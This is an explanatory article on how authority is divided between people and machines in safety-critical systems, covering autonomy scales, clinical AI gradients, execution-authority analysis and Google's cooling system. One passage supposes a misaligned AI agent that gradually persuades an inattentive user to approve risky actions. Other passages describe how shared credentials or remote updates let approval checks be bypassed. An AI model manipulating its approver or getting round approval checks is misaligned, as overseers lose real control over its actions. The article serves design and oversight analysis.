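# Decision support, automation and autonomous action: who holds authority in safety-critical systems

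## What do decision support, automation and autonomous action mean, and what is authority?

Decision support, automation and autonomous action are three ways of dividing authority between people and machines. The division matters most in safety-critical systems, such as hospital equipment, aircraft, chemical plants and weapons, where a mistake can injure or kill. Each term describes how a machine performs a function, which is a single job such as holding a temperature or proposing a route. In decision support, the function provides information to a person, and nothing in the controlled system changes until that person acts or approves. In automation, the function follows a rule that people set in advance, without approval each time. In autonomous action, the function selects an action and carries it out without approval each time. A single aircraft has many functions, and their arrangements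 can differ.

An infant incubator, the heated enclosure in which hospitals keep premature babies warm, could use decision support, automation or autonomous action. With decision support, software reads the baby's temperature and displays advice, such as to warm the air by half a degree. The nurse can follow the advice or ignore it, and the heater carries on as before unless the nurse changes its setting. With automation, the nurse sets a target temperature and a controller turns the heater up and down to hold it. Nobody approves each change in heat, but the nurse chose the target and engineers wrote the rule the controller follows. With autonomous action, the system sets the target temperature itself, based on its measurements of the baby, and applies it. The nurse may see the new target on the display, but the air is already warming by then. The heater could be identical in all three designs,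 and the software that only gives advice could be much more sophisticated than the other two systems.

Other documents use the words differently. In its *Human Factors Design Standard* (2003), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a machine independently doing a job that a human used to do, and it classes decision aids as automated systems too. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, treats as autonomous any capability that people delegate to a machine. The same device can therefore have different labels in different documents. The line between automation and autonomous action is blurry whichever definitions are used, because a fixed rule can also choose between actions, as a thermostat's does.

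### The control loop and four concepts

Decision support, automation and autonomous action are different ways of dividing a control loop between people and machines. A control loop is a repeating cycle of sensing the state of the world, deciding what to do and acting, which changes what is sensed next. In decision support, the machine may do all of the sensing and most of the deciding, but a person must approve the action or take it. In automation and autonomous action, the machine senses, decides and acts without waiting for a person.

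In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012) proposed four concepts for describing how humans and automated systems share a task: ability, authority, control and responsibility. They worked on highly automated cars, and most of their examples come from driving.

Control, in their account, means influencing a situation so that it develops, or stays, the way the controlling party prefers. This usually requires a complete loop, in which that party acts and sees the result. A driver who looks away from the road still steers but no longer sees where the car is going, and soon isn't controlling it in any useful sense.

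Ability is having the means or skill to perceive, choose a suitable action and perform it. It includes having the necessary resources, such as time. A skilled driver who needs two seconds to react but has only one lacks the ability to avoid the crash.

Authority is what an actor may and may not do. Designers usually grant it before anyone switches the system on, and investigators review it afterwards if somebody seems to have abused it. Flemisch and colleagues split it into two layers. Control authority is permission to carry out a given share of the control. Control change authority is permission to alter the shares, for instance by engaging an autopilot or taking the wheel back. A machine can have extensive control authority but no control change authority. For example, it may steer for hours, but only a human can start or end its control.

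People assign responsibility before an event to motivate care, and assess it afterwards, when somebody has to answer for the outcome. An operator's own sense of responsibility may differ from a court's judgment.

The authors then put three of the four in order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person or machine should have authority over only as much of the control task as they can manage, and should be responsible for no more than they have authority to perform. Control should sit with whoever has enough ability and authority, and whoever had more of the control should carry more of the responsibility. For example, a small child crossing a busy road on a parent's hand is worse at judging traffic, so the child has less say over when to cross, and people blame the parent if something goes wrong. In a driving example, the machine copes only if a human contributes at least 20% of the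 control, so authority to drive alone would exceed its ability.

The inequality is a sensible design norm, not a precise mathematical relation. The percentages are a drawing aid, and Flemisch and colleagues concede that people can rarely state responsibility as an exact number in advance. They argue for the ordering on grounds of fairness and prudence, without accident data comparing designs that respect it with designs that don't. Their extreme case of a violation, in which a machine performs the entire control task while the human operator keeps all of the responsibility, is hard to defend.

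Real designs sometimes break the norm deliberately. Flemisch and colleagues applied their scheme in HAVEit, a European Union project that built test cars and trucks with three modes, ranging from light assistance to a mode in which the vehicle did most of the driving. Ordinarily the driver chose the mode and the automation could only suggest a change. In an emergency too fast for human reactions, the automation could take full control without the driver's consent. The driver could still override it, despite no longer being able to handle the situation. Flemisch and colleagues call this an inconsistency, which they accepted because the liability law and regulations of the time required that drivers could always override the automation.

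The person or system with permission to control a vehicle may not be the one actually controlling it. The paper distinguishes notional control, the intended division of the work, from actual control, the division that an objective outsider would observe. For example, a driver may press a button to hand over the steering and assume the handover is complete, when the automation cannot accept it for some technical reason. Nobody is then steering, because the driver believes that the car is and the car's software still lists the driver as steering. For handovers from the car to the driver, HAVEit's designers made the car keep control until it had clear evidence that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a button press.

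Execution authority is the power to make a particular change in the world, whether or not any document grants it. Software that only displays advice has no execution authority, but a controller wired to a valve has some, even if the manual describes it as an aid to the operator.

### Ten levels, and the gap between approval and veto

The best-known scale for grading these arrangements comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Fully autonomous robots for such work were not yet feasible. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, the scale's levels were a way to get some of the benefit of autonomy by giving the computer part of a decision and leaving the rest to a person. The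 original table ran to three pages. Later authors condensed it to ten lines, which are paraphrased below.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | Nothing happens |
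| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

The right-hand column, which follows from the wording of the levels but is not part of the published scale, shows where authority passes from the person to the computer. At level 5 the computer needs per-instance approval, which means a person authorises each action before it happens. At level 6 the person has only a chance to object.

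An air traffic controller's software might propose a turn for one of two converging aircraft. Under approval, the software sends the instruction only if the controller clicks to accept it. Under veto, it sends the instruction after fifteen seconds unless the controller cancels it. If the controller is attentive and agrees with the proposal, both designs produce the same turn at nearly the same time. If the controller is busy with another aircraft, approval leaves the two planes flying on without an instruction, which may be very dangerous, while under veto one of them turns on an instruction that no human has judged. Which default is safer depends on whether a missed action or a wrong action does more harm.

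By the definitions at the start, decision support ends at level 5. The aviation safety site SKYbrary likewise assigns levels 2 to 5 to the decision support tools being introduced at controllers' workstations.

In the 1978 table, the level 6 computer informed the human "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the later ten-line version allows only a restricted time for a veto. Sheridan and Verplank had broken each level into elements: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it. Johnson and colleagues noticed that this list leaves out stopping the action, even though level 6 allows the human to do so. A veto is useful only if somebody is watching while the machine works and has a means of halting it.

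From level 6 upwards, the scale also fails to separate automation from autonomous action. A float valve that refills a tank and a program that works out its own repair plan could both be at level 10, because both act without human input or approval. The levels measure how much a person takes part in a decision, not how the machine arrives at its choice or who may change the rule or the target.

### Four stages

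A single number doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. These are the stages of the control loop, with sensing split into gathering and interpreting information. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The three researchers argued that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply take work off them, so they offered the model as an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far.

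If software collects and cross-checks radar returns without human help but leaves the controller to choose and send instructions, its level of automation is high for acquiring and analysing information and low for selecting and carrying out actions. A remotely operated arm can have the opposite profile, with a person looking through the camera and deciding what to grasp while the machine works out and performs every joint movement.

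The carrying-out stage matters most for authority because it is the only stage that changes the controlled system, but the earlier stages matter too. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power when a computer filters the options and the person has no other way of learning what they were. The person keeps execution authority but can choose only from the options that someone else's software presents. Such a filter ranks at level 3, well within decision support, yet it may determine the outcome more firmly than a level 6 system with an alert supervisor.

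### Are levels a mistake?

Quite a few specialists think debating levels of autonomy is unproductive. In 2012 the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to give up the debate. Its task force had seen the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions, and it judged the effort counter-productive.

Part of the complaint is that a single level cannot describe a whole mission. A mission consists of many functions, some running at once, and each can divide the work between human and computer differently. A drone might hold its course unaided while a person chooses every target for its camera. It is then operating at several levels at once, and the mixture changes between take-off and landing. The Defense Science Board also thought that people had misread Sheridan's scale by assuming that each level is harder to build and better to have than the one below. Planners who read it that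 way set milestones for the computer and neglected how well the computer and crew performed together. The board judged that this led to brittle designs that needed extra staff to work around the gaps.

The board's report says that plans for unmanned aircraft had assumed 20 continuous patrols, but demand rose to 85, and a single patrol could take 170 people to support. The board attributed this to demand exceeding what the system could handle, so the figures don't prove that level-based planning failed. They do show that a vehicle's autonomy is a poor guide to how many people are needed to support it.

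The board recommended replacing levels with three questions about a design: which users it serves, from the vehicle operator to the mission commander; how the division of work changes during a mission; and what trade-offs the designers make, such as giving up resilience to surprises for optimal results in expected conditions.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) start from the board's findings and reject the idea that autonomy is a single quantity. They argue that the word has at least two senses. Self-sufficiency is the capability to do a job without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They seldom exercised their capabilities for autonomous action, because NASA feared the consequences of a failure and had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage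 them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. A machine that is free to act in situations it cannot handle is a case of over-trust. This is close to the demand of Flemisch and colleagues that authority should not exceed ability, though the argument is different. Bradshaw and colleagues add that only people decide how to delegate authority to machines and bear responsibility for the consequences.

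Johnson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single scale by describing a machine at level 6 of a slightly adapted ten-level version. The machine generates options, selects one and acts, all at a person's direction. It is semi-autonomous by its level, fully autonomous in self-sufficiency because it can do all of the task work, and not at all self-directed because it does nothing except under human direction. All three descriptions are correct. How autonomous a machine is also depends on how the task is defined, and almost any machine is fully autonomous at a narrow enough task. The driverless cars that entered the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military-sponsored contest, were built to complete a set course with no driver, but they could not have gone out to fetch groceries. Some that failed the course could still follow a road when there was no traffic.

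Bradshaw and colleagues list further objections, including that levels encourage designers to picture simultaneous activity as a sequence and give little help with design itself. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber later noted the criticism that levels do not identify who is responsible for what a system does, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in authority. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions fail to match real-life observations.

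Much of this criticism applies to how people used the scale rather than to the scale itself. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says the scale was originally meant to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and was never intended to guide designers. The title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. A level is close to meaningless when applied to a whole drone, but it is still useful for describing what the machine will do if the person does not respond, provided it is applied to one function making one kind of decision. It can also be used to compare two designs for the same function.

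The FAA uses the levels in this way. In its design standard, it prints the ten-step list and advises that, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than level 4, suggesting a preferred option. This rules out the veto designs and also level 5, where the computer executes the action after a person approves. The advice is stricter than the definition of decision support because the person must perform the action as well as agree to it. This distinction would be hard to state briefly without a scale of levels.

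Coarser scales lose the distinction between executing an action on approval and executing it unless someone vetoes it. Vajda (2018), in *Automation framework*, summarises a literature review by Vagia and colleagues that found 19 distinct levels across the published scales, including separate levels for these two cases. Vajda then merges the list into four broad groups for everyday use. A system that picks an action and asks for confirmation falls under decision support. The next group up is called "human in the loop", although its systems execute the action first and inform the user afterwards, if at all.

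## How can one tell which of the three a given function is?

A four-step test can separate decision support, automation and autonomous action without a scale of levels.

1. Name the action as a change in the state of the world, with a before and an after. "Manages the infusion" is too vague to classify. "The pump's rate rises from 5 to 6 millilitres an hour" is a definite event.
2. List every route by which that change can come about, including routes that nobody is supposed to use. Manual controls, timeouts, maintenance modes and software updates all count.
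3. For each route, find the indispensable decisions, meaning those without which the change does not happen along that route. Silence does not count as a decision.
4. Take the routes that run through the function as it is now configured. If every one of them needs a person's decision about this particular action, the function is decision support. If any route lacks such a decision, the function can act by itself, and what remains is to ask where the choice of action comes from. If it comes from a rule that people fixed in advance, the function is automation. If the function selects the action itself, it is autonomous action.

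The first step, naming the action, can change the classification. UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska, spent $6.2 million on an upgrade that lets electronic medical records feed medication orders into its infusion pumps. In the planned workflow, a nurse scans the patient's wristband, the medication and the pump, then presses "start". If the action is "the rate appears on the pump's screen", the software is automation because it performs the action by a fixed rule. If the action is "the drug begins to flow", the software is decision support because nothing happens until the nurse presses the button. In either case, an observer on the ward would see a machine doing most of the work.

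The last question in the fourth step is harder to settle, and some specialists draw the line elsewhere. *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions*, a review of surgical technology, calls an action autonomous if the device interprets data beforehand and automatic if it doesn't. The review compares two powered staplers. Johnson & Johnson's Echelon fires when the surgeon activates it. Medtronic's Signia first measures the tissue, won't fire if the tissue is too thick or too thin, and stops if the tissue becomes too thick partway through. Only the Signia acts autonomously by the review's criterion. The four-step test treats firing and holding back as separate actions. Neither stapler fires unless the surgeon activates it, so the surgeon's decision is indispensable to firing in both. The Signia holds back by itself, but it does so by comparing a measurement with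 a limit, which counts as automation if engineers fixed the limit.

### One function, one action, one deployment

The test classifies one function performing one action in one deployment. The same AI model might draft letters for a doctor to sign in one hospital and send them unsigned in another, so the test can't classify a product or model as a whole.

Car makers already use a similar rule. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, applies them to whichever driving feature is engaged at the time. "A level 3 car" is therefore shorthand for a car that has a level 3 feature.

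For medical equipment, the international technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 divides the work more finely. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the report describes a device's degree of autonomy by four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. These functions resemble the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, but they include monitoring, which matters for stopping an action once it has begun.

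The deployment matters because the software alone often doesn't reveal who approves what. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review, tried to place published healthcare systems on Sheridan's scale but could assign a level in only 24 of 43 studies: three at level 4, ten at level 5 and eleven at level 7. Only four of the 43 systems were fully in use, so at least 20 of the 24 rated systems were not. Levels 5 and 7 differ in whether a person approves first, and that is still partly a plan for a system that no hospital has fully adopted.

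A function's classification can change from hour to hour, even within one deployment. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes that a separate mechanism enforce one of four permission states while a clinical AI runs: delegated execution, restricted execution, recommendation only, and human control. The permitted state would depend partly on the patient's condition and on how much room remains to correct a mistake. Under this design, a function could act alone in the morning and only advise in the afternoon, so classifying it would require specifying the time as well as the deployment.

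### A five-level gradient for clinical AI

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026), a viewpoint, sets out a scale based on approval. It classifies what it calls a task-action pair within its workflow, which is close to the unit described above. The last column below, added here, translates its levels into the three arrangements.

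| Level | Name | Who releases the action | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The person, who also decides what to do | Decision support |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The person, after reading the advice | Decision support |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The person, by authorising an action that the system has prepared | Decision support |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system, within set limits | Automation or bounded autonomous action |
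| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system | Autonomous action |

A function's level depends on who has execution authority and whether a person authorises each case. A fuller description of the arrangement also covers how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead its effects reach, and how far its scope can adapt.

A function moves from A1 to A2 when the system prepares actions in a form that other equipment can carry out, such as a completed drug order, though a person must still authorise each one. It moves from A2 to A3 when the system carries out actions without a person authorising the particular case. These boundaries match the steps from level 4 to 5 and from level 5 to 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

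A1 and A2 are both decision support, but they are separated because their faults can have different consequences. A fault at A1 puts bad advice on a screen, and somebody still has to act on it. At A2 a finished order is waiting, and a fault in the step that checks for authorisation could send it to a patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, also states that drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval is not equivalent to placing an order autonomously.

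Liu and Liu require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. "Explicit" rules out treating silence as consent, so a system that sends an order unless someone objects belongs at A3. "Informed" is much harder to verify, because a log can record a click but not whether the clinician understood the order. There is also evidence that people who approve a machine's proposals often stop checking them.

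The gradient is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether independent raters would assign the same level to the same system, so an A2 label is so far one assessor's reading of a workflow. Liu and Liu apply the gradient to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios only to illustrate the reasoning, and they call for independent evaluation of agreement between raters, feasibility and effects on care.

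Labels also don't carry over between schemes. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for AI agents, A2 means decision support in which the agent only gives advice. A1, one level lower, covers agents that carry out small local tasks. A1 ranks lower even though its agents act, because the scale also ranks systems by how far their effects spread. An error in a local task affects one operation, and the person who started the task can correct it directly, whereas bad advice may degrade many human decisions. A third scheme, *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, runs from L0 to L5 and places the move from advice to delegated execution at L3. A hospital that buys "an A2 system" should therefore check which scheme the label comes from.

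How much authority a function ought to have is a separate question. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) say that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice. For machines that touch or move patients, they suggest that competence is necessary but that the permitted authority should also depend on how recoverable a failure would be. They ask whether staff would detect the failure, could interrupt it, and could reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences are bounded. The effects of a wrong infusion rate are hard to reverse, because stopping the pump doesn't remove the drug already in the patient's blood.

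### Finding the parties that can cause an action

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, preprint, August 2026) presents a formal counterpart to the second and third steps of the test, a method for working out which parties, acting together, can cause a given action. Wu, Wang and Zhang all work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, a Chinese security company that funded the research and whose own system is the longest case study.

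They begin by separating powers that a word like "authorised" tends to blur. Six of their nine matter most here:

- Proposing is submitting a request.
- Approving is affirming one particular request.
- Commanding is turning a request into an instruction that equipment can act on.
- Vetoing is blocking the action along a given route, which may leave other routes open.
- Updating is changing the rules that later decisions will follow.
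- Executing is making the change happen.

The other three are deciding whether a rule permits a request, evaluating the rules in force, and controlling the records of what happened. Execution differs from these because the method never assigns it to a single component. It belongs to any party or group that controls everything some route requires. It doesn't depend on legitimacy, so an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can cause exactly what the administrator could.

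A party here is what Wu and colleagues call a trust domain, meaning everything under common control. Separate machines count as one party if the same administrator can update them all. A company may require two of three managers to approve a payment, but if one office can reset all three managers' credentials, that office can supply both approvals.

The method then lists the routes to an action and the parties each route needs. In simplified notation:

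EA(X, a) ⟺ some feasible route w to a has Req(w) ⊆ X

MinimalEA(X, a) ⟺ EA(X, a) ∧ ∀Y ⊊ X: ¬EA(Y, a)

EA stands for execution authority, a is the action, X is a set of parties, and Req(w) is the set of parties that route w requires. The first line means that X can cause the action if, for at least one route, X includes every party that the route requires. The second means that X is a minimal sufficient set if it can cause the action and no smaller subset of X can. An action may have several minimal sufficient sets, and if one of them has a single member, that party can cause the action alone.

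Wu and colleagues analyze an appliance that produces digital signatures. Normally, one party sends the command and another controls a checkpoint that accepts or refuses it, so both are needed. A third party can bypass the checkpoint by installing maintenance firmware and signing through the maintenance mode. The minimal sets of parties that can produce a signature are therefore {commander, checkpoint} and {maintainer}. A diagram of the normal workflow would show the checkpoint as the final gate and might omit the maintainer.

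A function's nominal authority, which is what the documents give it, can differ from its effective authority, which depends on how the system is built and used each day. An engineer can establish the part that depends on construction before anyone uses the system. Wu and colleagues identify four ways a checkpoint can fail to add independent control: another party may be able to change its rule, supply everything it needs in order to accept, switch it off, or bypass it. An engineer can look for each of these in the software, the wiring and the list of who holds which passwords.

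Their analysis of Havenlon's own system found a case of the first two. According to the company's documents, a user and a cloud service must jointly authorise signing, and the ordinary route needs five parties. In the source code the researchers inspected, however, the computer that sends requests could also replace the certificates used to check both authorisations. With its own certificates installed, it could sign in place of the user and the cloud service, which cuts the required parties from five to three. The computer still can't sign alone, because two hardware modules have to take part. The researchers deserve credit for publishing an unflattering result about their employer's design. But the source code isn't public, so outsiders can't check the finding, which concerns that code and not devices in use.

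The method depends on a complete list of routes. If the analyst forgets a debugging port, the algebra won't reveal any minimal set that the port adds. Deciding which components share an owner also requires judgment. Wu and colleagues tested the method only on cases they had constructed and on Havenlon's system. They didn't record how long the analysis took, and nobody has shown that two analysts would list the same routes. The formula also treats people and machines alike. It identifies the parties that a route needs, but to classify a function, somebody must then determine which of those parties are people deciding about the case in hand.

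### An invented example: the infusion pump

In an invented example, an infusion pump is giving a patient a drug at 5 millilitres an hour. AI software reads the patient's blood pressure and drafts a change to 6. The draft appears on the pump, which applies it once a clinician approves it with a personal credential. The action is the rise from 5 to 6 for this patient on this occasion.

The parties are A (whoever controls the AI software), C (the clinician) and V (the company that makes the pump). The initial assumptions are that the pump applies approved drafts mechanically, that nobody can alter its software and that nobody shares a credential.

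The pump's rate can be changed in two ways. The AI can draft the change and the clinician approve it, which requires {A, C}. Or the clinician can type the new rate on the pump's keypad, as staff still need to do in emergencies and when the network is down, which requires only {C}. Because {A, C} contains {C}, the only minimal set is {C}. Only the clinician can change the rate alone, so the drafting function is decision support, at level A2 of the clinical gradient.

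**Approval by timeout.** Suppose the hospital, worried about slow responses, sets the pump to apply any draft that nobody rejects within ten minutes. If the clinician is busy with another patient and never sees the draft, the pump applies it anyway, so A is sufficient and the minimal sets become {A} and {C}.

The result is different if the clinician is watching the screen and could press "reject". Wu and colleagues count a decision not to refuse as a contribution, so this route still requires {A, C}, and the only minimal set is {C}, as it was under approval. The formula therefore can't distinguish approval from a veto that someone could use. The four-step test can, because under it silence is not a decision. Whether or not the clinician is watching, the AI chose the rate and the draft now takes effect without anyone's approval, so the function has become autonomous action.

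**A shared credential.** Suppose the pump has no timeout, but the AI software connects to it through the ward's general account, which nurses also use to approve changes. The pump still requires and records an approval, but the software can supply it, so the minimal sets are again {A} and {C}. The sets describe what each party can do, even if the software never uses this power. That matters because a fault or an intruder could use an ability that the designers never intended. The log wouldn't help much afterwards, because approvals by the software and by nurses would appear under the same account name. Giving the software its own account, with permission to draft changes but not to approve them, restores the original result.

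**A remote update.** With separate accounts in place, suppose the manufacturer (V) can install new pump software over the network without asking the hospital. If that software can set the rate directly, V can cause the change alone, and the minimal sets are {C} and {V}. The AI's position hasn't changed, since its drafts still need approval, but the hospital's belief that only a clinician can alter the rate is no longer true.

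A more limited update might only remove the pump's approval requirement. The AI's draft would then take effect automatically, on a route that requires both A and V but not the clinician. The minimal sets would be {C} and {A, V}.

| Design | Minimal sets | What the AI's drafting function is |
|---|---|---|
| Personal approval | {C} | Decision support |
| Timeout, clinician absent | {A}, {C} | Autonomous action |
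| Timeout, clinician watching | {C} | Autonomous action |
| Shared credential | {A}, {C} | Decision support on paper, autonomous action in effect |
| Update that can set the rate | {C}, {V} | Decision support |
| Update that can remove the approval check | {C}, {A, V} | Decision support until the manufacturer installs the update |

The last row raises a difficulty for the test: if the mere possibility of an update disqualified a function, hardly any device that its maker can update remotely would count as decision support. It is more practical to classify the function as currently configured, name separately whoever holds revision authority (the power to change a function's rule, target or limits), and repeat the test after each change. The hospital could also require its own engineers to accept every update before the pump installs it. If the manufacturer can't bypass that requirement, the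 hospital's engineers, H, become part of both update routes, which then need {H, V} and {A, H, V}.

The manual for the shared-credential design could truthfully state that the pump requires approval for every draft. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, warns against relying on such statements because a required signature documents a checkpoint but doesn't by itself demonstrate meaningful decision authority. It adds that the signer needs enough information, time, competence and independence, and a practical means of stopping the process. A wiring diagram and a list of accounts can show whether the means of stopping exists, but whether a nurse has time to read the draft depends on how many patients the ward has that night.

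## Why can a highly capable AI system remain decision support?

A highly capable AI system can remain decision support because being able to do a job well doesn't give it the authority to act. Switching to a better model improves the advice, but it doesn't connect the model to a valve or remove the need for a nurse to press "approve".

Flemisch and colleagues proposed that authority shouldn't exceed ability. This norm sets a maximum for a system's authority but no minimum, so a system that could run a plant alone may have permission only to comment on how people run it.

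Designers can change a system's authority without changing its capability, and in that sense the two are independent. But among systems in use, the more capable ones probably have more authority on average, because people are more willing to hand a job to a machine that does it well.

### One agent and five kinds of user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an AI agent's autonomy is a design decision. AI agents are programs that use AI models to act through tools such as a web browser. The essay uses "autonomy" to mean how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

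The paper's main example is an agent that helps produce a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools, working environment and user's request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. The last column below, which is not in the paper, translates the five roles into the terms used so far.

| User's role | How the agent works | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
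| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages, while the user plans and directs the work | Decision support |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks with the user, who can take over its work at any time | A mixture, task by task |
| Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking the user for preferences and feedback | Mostly autonomous action |
| Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval | Autonomous action, except where it must ask |
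| Observer | Does everything, while the user can only read the logs or switch it off | Autonomous action |

In this scheme, an "approver" is a user who can list in advance which actions need approval, and the agent does most of the rest without asking. The term could be mistaken for level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a person authorises every action. The user can also be another AI, so an agent that needed a second AI's permission for every step would have an approver, but it wouldn't be decision support because no person would be deciding.

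Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day without supervision. Another agent may have many tools but still keep stopping to ask its user what to do.

Feng and colleagues sketched the five versions but did not build or compare them. The sketches show that the designs are possible, but not how users would behave in each role. The proposed method for measuring autonomy also mixes the two properties that the essay separates. An evaluator would run the agent without help, then increase user involvement until the agent reached a chosen score, and assign an autonomy level based on the involvement it needed. An agent could fail the run without help because it isn't capable enough, or because its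 developers made it wait for permission. The score can't distinguish these cases, although a log of what the user contributed might.

Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that demands expertise, where an agent's mistakes would have serious consequences. They also give a reason for leaving people out: users who intervene when the information is too complex for them to understand may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. If a very capable system remains advisory, some of the reviewer's corrections will therefore be wrong.

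Greater capability can also weaken the limits on an AI system's authority. The essay leaves open how to detect a misaligned agent, one whose objectives conflict with its user's, that gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve risky actions. A more capable agent would presumably be more persuasive, so it would have more influence over decisions even though the user still had to approve them.

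### A survey of AI in IT operations

Companies that run large online services use AI to diagnose faults, such as a slow payment page. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed this work and graded each system by the strongest thing it did without a new human decision. An L0 system scores or ranks data, and an L1 system makes recommendations. An L2 system chooses its own queries to investigate a fault but changes nothing. An L3 system carries out an action that a person has explicitly approved, while an L4 system carries out reversible actions of kinds that people approved in advance. Model size, fluent language and the number of cooperating agents do not affect the grade.

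Of the 22 audited systems based on language models, 14 were at L1, six at L2, none at L3 and two at L4. One of the L1 systems, mABC, uses a panel of specialised AI agents that vote on the cause of a fault, but its output is still advice. Narya, an older system outside the 22, predicts failures and takes preventive action to protect virtual machines. It has a narrow set of actions to choose from, but it carries them out itself, and a fifteen-month comparison in live use measured the results.

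Zhao and colleagues plot authority on one axis and the stage of the incident, from detection to learning, on the other. They also give a formal rule for agents, shown here in simplified notation:

d = a ⟹ a ∈ A_allowed

The agent might next decide to make a query, run a test, take an action, ask for help or stop. It may take only actions in A_allowed, the set of actions permitted without a new human decision. New evidence can change which action the agent prefers, but it can't add actions to the set. For a pure adviser, the set is empty and stays empty however good the adviser becomes. This rule holds only if the agent has no authority to change the set.

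The survey is good evidence that the two properties don't always go together, but it can't show that they are uncorrelated. The second axis records which part of the job a system does, not how well it does it. The grades also describe what each system did when researchers evaluated it, and they may have withheld authority from systems that weren't good enough to have it. On OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark of 335 software failures, the best reported system identified the cause in only 11.34% of cases. An operations team would have had good reason not to let that system restart servers, though newer models may do much better.

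Under the four-step test, an L2 system acts autonomously if the named action is running a query, but it is decision support if the named action is changing the service's settings.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Cooling in Google's data centres is an example of a change in authority. It relies on pumps, chillers and cooling towers, which interact in ways that are hard to capture in formulas. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described software that recommended how to run this equipment. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described a successor that controlled it directly.

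| Step | 2016 system | 2018 system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Uses data from thousands of sensors | Takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes |
| Prediction | Neural networks predict energy efficiency, and temperature and pressure over the next hour | Neural networks predict how combinations of actions will affect energy use |
| Selection | Recommends actions that it predicts will stay within operating limits | Discards actions in which it has low confidence, then picks those that use least energy within safety constraints |
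| Checking | Operators vet the recommendation | The local control system checks the actions against its own constraints |
| Execution | Operators make the change | The local control system makes the change |

The 2016 system was decision support because no recommendation took effect until an operator applied it. The 2018 system took bounded autonomous action. Operators defined the safety constraints, but the software selected the settings without anyone approving each one. The local control system's check was a second fixed limit, not an approval, because no person took part in it.

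Operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules. The system also switched automatically to a neutral state if it violated a safety constraint. Otherwise, the software's settings took effect without any action by an operator. The software produced a set of actions every five minutes, so approving each set would have required 288 decisions a day.

Descriptions at the time blurred the difference between recommending actions and controlling the system. Evans and Gao's chart of a test day uses the label "ML Control" for the periods when the recommendations were on. InfoQ's *DeepMind AI Program Increases Google Data Center Cooling Power Usage Efficiency* (2016) described the program as "in charge of managing a data center's control systems". Gamble and Gao later made clear that operators had vetted and implemented the actions.

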